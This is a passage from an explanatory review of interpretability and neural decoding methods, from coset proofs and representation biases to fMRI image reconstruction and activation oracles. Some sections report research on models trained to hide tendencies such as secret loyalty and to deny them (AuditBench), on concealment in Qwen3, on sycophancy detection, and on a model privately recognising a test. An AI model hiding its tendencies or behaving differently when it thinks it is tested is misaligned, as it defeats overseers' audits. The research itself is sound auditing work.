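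Stander and colleagues also tested their theory by changing the network and measuring its accuracy, and the results were as they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 cannot form the cosets the theory requires, so these networks must work in some other way.

| Change to the network | Accuracy at combining shuffles | Accuracy at adding modulo 53 |
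|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the values for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |

The coset theory correctly predicted how the changes would affect the shuffling network, but the same changes had the same effects on a network to which the theory cannot apply. The correct predictions were therefore only weak evidence for the theory, although different results could have counted against it.

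### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations with a method that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
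2. Calculate a margin *M*, the least by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other.
3. Calculate a limit *L* on how much the real network's weights could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which *M* is greater than *L*. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network's margin can differ from that by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the margin could differ by 6, the proof guarantees nothing for that input, though the network may still be right. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it wrong, because the third step checks the real weights.

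Trying all 14,400 inputs also proves how accurate the network is, without any explanation, so an explanation has to make the proof shorter. Wu and colleagues' explanation does this by using symmetry. The idealised network has the same margin for every input, so they need to check only one. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, and trying every input took 2.20. For six items, which can be shuffled in 720 ways, the work would grow about 36-fold with their method and 216-fold with the exhaustive one, if the number of units stayed the same.

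| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 0% |
| Matrix multiplication (Chughtai and colleagues) | no separate figure |
| Sets of points (Wu and colleagues), all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Sets of points, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% |

Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because a low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. To turn an informal explanation into a proof, they had to assume the worst about everything it left open, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is still strong evidence for an explanation.

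Their own average of 50.4% is also misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks that failed departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points. They identified the 55 networks that fit the explanation only after examining these failures, so the 91.7% does not predict the result on new networks. But the method did expose a gap in their understanding that they had missed when looking at the units, because all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier teams described.

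This kind of proof also makes it harder to rescue a false theory with a complicated alignment map. A lookup table with an entry for every input would take at least as long to check as trying every input. However, two explanations that describe the same weights in different terms might both give short proofs and strong guarantees. The method is also hard to use on larger networks because small differences between the real and idealised networks add up from layer to layer, which Gross and colleagues identified as a major obstacle.

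### Strong signals and weak ones

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two tasks at once, unlike the single-task networks above. It received a list of zeros and ones and had to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one depended on them in a highly non-linear way. After training, the network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs.

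In the last layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard answer for only about 5%. The network computed both answers as weighted sums of this layer's activity, and both were correct. The size of a signal was therefore a poor guide to how well the network computed the answer.

This matters because many analyses treat the largest signals as the most important. One of them, representational similarity analysis, compares two systems by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce very different activity in one also do so in the other. Suppose that one unit stores the easy answer as 3 or −3 and another stores the hard answer as 1 or −1. The squared distance between the activity for two inputs is then as follows:

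| The two inputs differ in | Network with both answers | Network with only the easy one | Network with only the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy answer | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| The hard answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both answers | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The distances in the first network have a correlation of 0.99 with those in the easy-only network and −0.41 with those in the hard-only network. An analyst would conclude that the first network does only the easy task. If it had stored both answers as 1 or −1, both correlations would have been 0.5. Changing the size of a signal therefore changes the conclusion, even though a later stage that needs only the sign could read both answers equally well in either case.

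Lampinen and colleagues report the same distortion in trained networks. Networks trained on both an easy task and a hard one looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on several easy tasks than like one another.

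The easy task takes up more of a network's activity than the hard one partly because networks usually learn it first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the activity. Training on the hard task first reduced the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a non-linear answer in several ways, which spreads the signal over different patterns in different networks. Answers that come up more often in the training data also get stronger signals.

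It isn't clear that we should call this a bias in the network. An experimenter has to change the activity more to alter a strong signal than a weak one, so the difference in size has consequences. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, and say that the problem lies in what researchers infer. Ignoring size would not help, because much of the weaker activity has no effect on the output. Swapping or silencing activity helps only if researchers choose the right target, and they often choose targets using the same analyses that favour strong signals. They may then correctly confirm that a strong signal matters and never look for a weak one that also matters.

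Researchers don't yet know whether brains have similar biases. If they do, a close match between an AI model and a brain area might reflect only the simplest things that both compute. Researchers often judge such a match against how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, but two people's brain activity might look different even when they are computing the same difficult thing.

### Adding numbers that a decoder cannot read

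A signal can even be invisible to a decoder while the system uses it. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a set of techniques for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it first. A simple version works with single digits, keeping only the last digit of every result. To hide a digit, the system adds a secret key to it:

| | First digit | Second digit | Sum |
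|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Key | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Hidden value | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The system adds the hidden values, 7 and 3, and gets 0. It separately adds the keys, 4 and 8, and gets 2. Subtracting 2 from 0 gives 8, which is the right answer. The system never works with the true digits before this subtraction.

If the system picks new keys at random each time, a hidden 7 is equally likely to stand for any digit from 0 to 9. A decoder given only the hidden values can do no better than chance, however flexible it is and however much data it has. On Pohl and colleagues' measure, the hidden value's sensitivity to the true digit is zero. A decoder also given the keys can recover every digit, just as de-Wit and colleagues' receiver could read a message using its copy of the noise.

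An intervention would still show that the hidden values affect the answer. If an experimenter changes the first hidden value from 7 to 9 and leaves the keys alone, the system answers 0 instead of 8, as it would if the first digit had been 5. Failing to decode a variable from some activity is therefore not evidence that the system doesn't use that activity to compute with the variable.

Lampinen and colleagues present encryption as an extreme case, not as a model of the brain. They note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such limits may favour simpler arrangements in brains and trained networks. This is plausible, since decoders succeed so often, but it is an assumption about which systems are likely to arise, and decoding alone cannot test it.

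### Benchmarks with a planted mechanism

Even a small network can take years to understand, and experts may still disagree about how it works. Some researchers therefore start with a mechanism and build a network that implements it. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights are much tidier than those that training produces. For *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to carry out chosen algorithms. During training, they repeatedly swapped activity between inputs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the algorithm predicted or when parts outside the planned mechanism affected the output.

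Aaron Mueller and colleagues included one of these networks, along with four ordinary language models, in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms. One part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best, while the features that sparse autoencoders found were no better than the model's individual units. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because distributed alignment search is given the variable to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to divide up the activity without that information. The result suggests that researchers are better at testing a theory they already have than at discovering one from the activity.

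Other benchmarks plant features directly in artificial activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from features they had chosen and trained sparse autoencoders on it. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 9% of the features. On activity from real language models, whose true features are unknown, autoencoders with some parts left random scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial features that overlap and correlate as those in language models seem to. On this benchmark, one type of autoencoder became better at reproducing the activity without learning the true features.

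*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, uses models with known behaviours rather than known mechanisms. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent tried to identify each model's tendency using various tools. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for questioning the model and analysing its answers alone. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent.

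A method that fails on these benchmarks has a serious problem, because the planted mechanisms are mostly simpler than what language models learn. Success is harder to interpret, partly because Gupta and colleagues planted their mechanisms using swaps. This may favour methods that also use swaps to find mechanisms, much as Sutter and colleagues' planted networks favoured linear maps. A learned network may also run several imperfect versions of an algorithm at once, as Zhong and colleagues often found with the Pizza algorithm.

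A tool's success rate at finding a hidden tendency also depends partly on how researchers trained the tendency into the model. In *AuditBench*, tendencies were easier to detect in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. Nobody knows which training method best resembles the way a model might acquire such a tendency by accident.

Wu and colleagues found that an explanation verified in one trained network may not hold in another, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

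## Decoders that describe activity in words

Most decoders produce a number or choose between a few options, but some now produce a picture or a sentence. Researchers build these by connecting recorded activity to a generative model, which has learned what pictures or sentences are usually like from a huge collection of images or texts. The model can fill in whatever the activity leaves out, and the result looks just as convincing when little of it comes from the activity.

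A simpler kind of decoder has the same weakness. Glaser and colleagues point out that some decoders of an animal's location combine its brain activity with how often it visits each place, so their answers mix the two. Suppose a rat spends 90% of its time at one end of a track. If the electrode fails, the decoder can name that end every time and still be right 90% of the time. In effect, it rates each possible description by

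*p*(description | activity) ∝ *p*(activity | description) × *p*(description)

The last factor is the decoder's prior, the probability it gave each description before it received any activity. If the activity contains nothing relevant, the factor before it is the same for every description, so the answer depends only on the prior. A researcher can easily inspect a location decoder's prior, but the prior of an image or text generator is spread over millions or billions of weights.

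### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Systems that reconstruct what a person is looking at from fMRI usually have two main parts. A translator, often a linear decoder, converts the activity into a list of image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Earlier papers had reported realistic reconstructions from both using the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain responses per person to photographs.

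Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced those results. They then applied both methods to another dataset, in which the test pictures came from different categories than the training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. When the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, both methods produced realistic images that were nothing like it. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. Yukiyasu Kamitani, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop iCNN, so the comparison is not fully independent.

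The Natural Scenes Dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its pictures fell into about 40 clusters, each of which Shirakawa and colleagues could describe with one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures. A linear translator depends heavily on this overlap, because its prediction is always a weighted sum of the features it was trained on:

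*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the feature lists of the *n* training pictures, and the weights *m* depend on the new brain activity. If one feature measures stripes and is zero in every training picture, its predicted value will also be zero when the person looks at a zebra, whatever their brain activity.

To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data. For pictures from the missing cluster, often none of the translator's predictions matched the right cluster. Yet the same translator often still beat chance on a popular measure of success, the share of predictions that are closer to the right picture than to one other test picture.

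That measure is very easy to score well on. Suppose the pictures are divided equally among 40 categories, and a system always recovers the category but nothing else. It will choose the right picture from a random pair about 99% of the time, because the two pictures rarely share a category. With 100 candidates spread evenly over the 40 categories, it will be right about 40% of the time, and only 1% if all 100 come from one category. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends hard identification tasks. It also warns against measuring success with the same image features that the system used to build the picture, since this only checks that the system is consistent with itself.

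Selecting the best results can make even meaningless data look informative. StableDiffusionReconstruction generated five pictures for each test image, and its developers showed the one that most resembled the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test pictures, which destroyed any information about which picture the person had seen. They then followed the same procedure and still got convincing reconstructions. If a generator has a 20% chance of producing a good match by luck, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time. *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (2023), which introduced Brain-Diffuser, did not select pictures in this way. It also included some failures, such as a child in place of a monkey and a sea that was not in the photograph.

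Shirakawa and colleagues also gave each generator the true features of a picture, as if the translator had worked perfectly. The two newer systems produced the right kind of scene, but it did not look like the original, so no improvement in reading the brain could have made them show what the person saw. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, concludes that realism is weak evidence of success and recommends measuring how much the output depends on the brain signal. That measurement is especially important for imagined pictures, because nobody has the original to compare with.

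### Sentences from scalp recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several teams have trained systems to take EEG recorded while a person reads and output the text being read. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a well-known system. In this system, one network converts the EEG for each word into inputs for BART, a language model already trained to write English.

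The system's developers had tested it with teacher forcing, which means that the program gives the model the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. A model that receives "the United States House of" can guess "Representatives" without any brain data. Jo and colleagues therefore tested the system with and without this help. They also replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, testing or both. The scores below are roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the true sentence:

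| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The system did no better with EEG than with noise. Without teacher forcing, it turned the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review into a sentence about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946. Many of its other outputs also began with "He was", probably because its training data included Wikipedia biographies.

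When Jo and colleagues replaced BART with another language model, T5, and tested it without teacher forcing, T5 scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher when trained and tested on EEG than when trained and tested on noise. The difference could reflect real information in the EEG or chance. The experiment is strong evidence against these systems, but it doesn't show that EEG contains no information about what people read. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that developers of several later systems still rely on teacher forcing to evaluate them.

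### Questions about a picture someone saw

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) describes CorText, a system that answers questions about a picture using only fMRI activity from the person who looked at it. CorText divides the cortex into regions, and a small network for each region converts that region's activity into the kind of input that the language model Llama 3.1 normally receives for a word. A user can ask what is in the picture, how many people there are or where something is.

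As a control for CorText, Bosch and colleagues trained a system on shuffled brain data. CorText typically scored 0.81 for one participant on a measure of how well a caption fits a picture. Human captions averaged 0.87, and the control scored 0.46. The control gave nearly the same sentence for every picture. CorText also answered detailed questions better than the control, so its answers depend on brain activity.

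CorText used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so Bosch and colleagues also tested it on categories left out of its training. A version trained without brain activity for zebras described zebras as horses or giraffes, sometimes on a savanna. When they asked it whether these images showed a zebra, a surfer or an aeroplane, every usable answer was "zebra". A version trained without surfers did equally well on surfers, and one trained without aeroplanes was right about aeroplanes 58.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Another version trained without any of the three categories also did well, which suggests that the others were not just choosing whichever category they did not recognise.

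CorText therefore does more than sort brain activity into familiar categories. But its mistakes are plausible, such as confusing surfers with skateboarders, so they are hard to notice without the picture. If CorText describes a giraffe on a savanna, the savanna might come from the brain activity, or Llama might have added it because giraffes usually live there. A test with shuffled data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because shuffling removes information about both the animal and the background. A better control would compare CorText's answers for two pictures of giraffes, one on a savanna and one in a zoo.

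### Labels for single units

In artificial networks, researchers have used language models to name what individual units respond to. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), with GPT-4 explaining the 307,200 units of the older model GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activated the unit, with the unit's activation at each word, and writes a short label.
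2. GPT-4 receives the label and new passages without activations, and predicts how active the unit will be at each word.
3. A program scores the label by how closely the predictions correlate with the unit's real activations.

More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly. Scoring is useful because it tests a label's predictions, but the label "round" would still score well in the original set of 100 for unit A, which responds to red objects.

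Working from the strongest examples makes this kind of mistake more likely. Of the 50 objects that activate A, 45 are round. If a researcher picks ten of the 50 at random, there is a 31% chance that all ten are round. GPT-4 could then reasonably label A "round objects", although it was given no examples of round objects that do not activate A.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had already reported a related problem in a language model. They collected the sentences that most activated a unit in each of several datasets. Within one dataset, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, which suggested that the unit stood for a simple concept, but the same unit's top sentences in another dataset had a different theme. Each dataset covers only part of the range of activations that English sentences can produce in BERT, so its top sentences tend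 to have similar activations and resemble each other. The themes were real patterns in those sentences, but the unit responded to something more complicated than any of them. The same thing happened with directions that combined many units.

Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels from OpenAI's project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each label as a claim that the unit is active for everything that fits the label and for nothing else. A unit labelled "days of the week", for example, should respond to "Tuesday" but not to "March". Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also swapped the units' activity between inputs to test whether the model used that activity as the label implied, and found little or no effect. This second result might be due more to testing single units than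 to the labels, since models often spread a concept across many units.

### Language models trained to read activations

A language model can also answer questions about a whole pattern of activity. Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed training models to do this in *LatentQA* (2024), and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the idea to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, called the target. The researcher saves the target's activations on some text, then gives the oracle a question preceded by a placeholder for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's processing, its own activity *h* at each placeholder becomes

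*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ (*v* / ‖*v*‖)

where *v* is the saved activation and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers. The saved activation keeps its direction but gets the same length as the activity already there. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. In one of three tests with different kinds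 of secret, however, the best method that only prompted the target did better than the oracle.

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. At Anthropic, they trained two models together. One turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the other uses only the description to produce a reconstructed activation *ĥ*(*z*). Training rewards the pair for making the average of

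‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

as small as possible. The descriptions in their experiments allowed the second model to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and reports that the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this.

Accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the formula requires *z* to make sense to a person. In practice the descriptions are readable, partly because both models are first trained on summaries of text, but they sometimes include false details. For example, the description for a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention.

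A description could also achieve a good reconstruction by repeating the input. The second model starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers, so it could compute much the same activation as the target if *z* reproduced the original text. The researcher would then learn little more from the description than from reading the text.

### Does the description go beyond the text?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this problem in methods that preceded activation oracles. A common test of these methods was to ask for facts about something in the target model's input, such as the currency of a country. A model trained to read Llama's activations answered 64% of these questions correctly, and an ordinary copy of Llama given only the input text and the question scored the same. With Ministral, the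 copy given only the text and the question did better than the model trained to read activations, by 68% to 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most of the questions, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as reading the activations directly. The trained readers' scores are therefore no evidence that they do anything other than recover the text, though this result doesn't prove that they work that way.

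A better test uses facts that are absent from both the prompt and the reader's training data. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. They then gave the target a person's name and tested whether the reader could identify the other facts from the target's activations, but it gave no correct answers. In a further experiment, they trained the reader, but not the target, on facts about invented people. A reader that relied only on the target's activations should have failed, since the target had not been trained on those facts, but the reader was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing may account for part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

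Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test by randomly assigning ordinary foods and sports to fictional people. They did not train their oracles on these facts or on activations from the models that had learned them. Oracles for three publicly available models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because the assignments were random, the oracles could not have inferred the answers from the names. Although they were usually wrong, they therefore recovered some information that was in neither the prompt nor their training.

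An oracle's results may depend on which copy of the target it starts from. In a test described in a LessWrong post on activation oracles, an oracle that started from a model that already had the quirk it was supposed to detect rarely identified it. If a model acquires a behaviour in its earliest training, researchers may have no earlier copy without that behaviour to start from.

### Removing or changing the activity

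If a description comes from the activity, it should get worse when the researcher removes the activity or replaces it with noise. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran this test on oracles for Qwen3, a Chinese model whose answers conceal information it has learned about the Tiananmen protests and other sensitive subjects. The oracles seemed to reveal the hidden information, but they sometimes revealed more when they received no activations, probably because training them as oracles had weakened their own tendency to censor.

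Researchers can also compare cases where the text near the activations is the same but the target model is in a different state. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, then took activations from phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both kinds, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing. In another experiment, they changed the mistake a model was about to correct but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

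Other results were more favourable. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's activity, too little for another language model to detect any difference in the text. The oracle detected the change, so it must have used something other than the words.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on questions about what a model would go on to write, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text so far. The new oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though they still invented details often. They also found that some poor results came from the way researchers had scored the answers. On one task, an oracle had to judge whether a model was telling a user what they wanted to hear. It nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. But when researchers compared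 how strongly it favoured "yes" in two cases, one where the model was doing this and one where it wasn't, the oracle ranked them correctly 83% of the time.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can filter out some errors. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time when they used one answer. It was right 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The oracle's answers can also agree because of a consistent bias. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

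Another way to test a description is to edit the activity based on it and check whether the target's behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Their method's description of the model's activity before it wrote the second line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, replaced related words such as "carrot", and turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding a large enough multiple of the difference between these activations to the model's activity changed the ending to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

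The result shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that can control the rhyme. But as with the direction for weddings, this is weak evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit". Removing only the part of the activity that corresponds to "rabbit" would be more informative. If the model had planned that rhyme, it should then choose another one or fail to rhyme. Removing an equally large part unrelated to rabbits should not change the couplet.
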